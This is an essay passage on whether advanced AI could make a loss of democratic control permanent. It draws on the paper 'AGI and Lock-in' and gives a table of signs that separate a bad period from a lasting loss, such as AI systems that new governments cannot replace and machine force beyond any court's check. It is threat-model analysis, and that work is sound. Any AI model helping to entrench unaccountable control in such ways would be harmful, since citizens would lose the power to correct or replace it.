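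*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people could solve several of these problems. Software does not age, and its operators can keep many copies and compare them to detect changes in its goals. An institution run by such systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years. But the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. A single country would not meet that condition unless it could dominate the others. Lasting control is therefore much harder to achieve than a long dictatorship, and the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen nearly everywhere to become permanent.

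### Telling a lasting loss from a bad period

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in the courts and security forces. None of these measures is enough alone because, for example, workers' share of income can fall while their votes still count. The table adds signs that follow from the argument about dependence.

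| What to watch | Ordinary bad period | Possible lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Governments can lose, and their successors gain real control of the state | New leaders take office but cannot change or replace the AI systems that do the state's work |
| Public money | It comes mainly from taxes on wages and spending | It comes mainly from AI profits |
| Force | Many people must carry out an order, and some can refuse | A few people can order machines to use force, and no court or other agency can stop them |
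| Strikes and protests | They cost the government something and sometimes win concessions | Work continues without the strikers, and the government ignores them |
| Suppliers | The state can switch to another AI provider | One provider or one official can shut down essential services |

By these standards, Hungary had a long bad period under Orbán. But his government still needed workers, taxpayers and officials, so its defeat does not show what would happen under a government that no longer needed them.

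A country can also stay undemocratic for decades for reasons unrelated to AI, as North Korea has. The changes in public money and the use of force are more useful warnings because they could appear while elections still work. Waiting to see whether a government can still lose an election would give a clearer answer, but it might come too late to act on.
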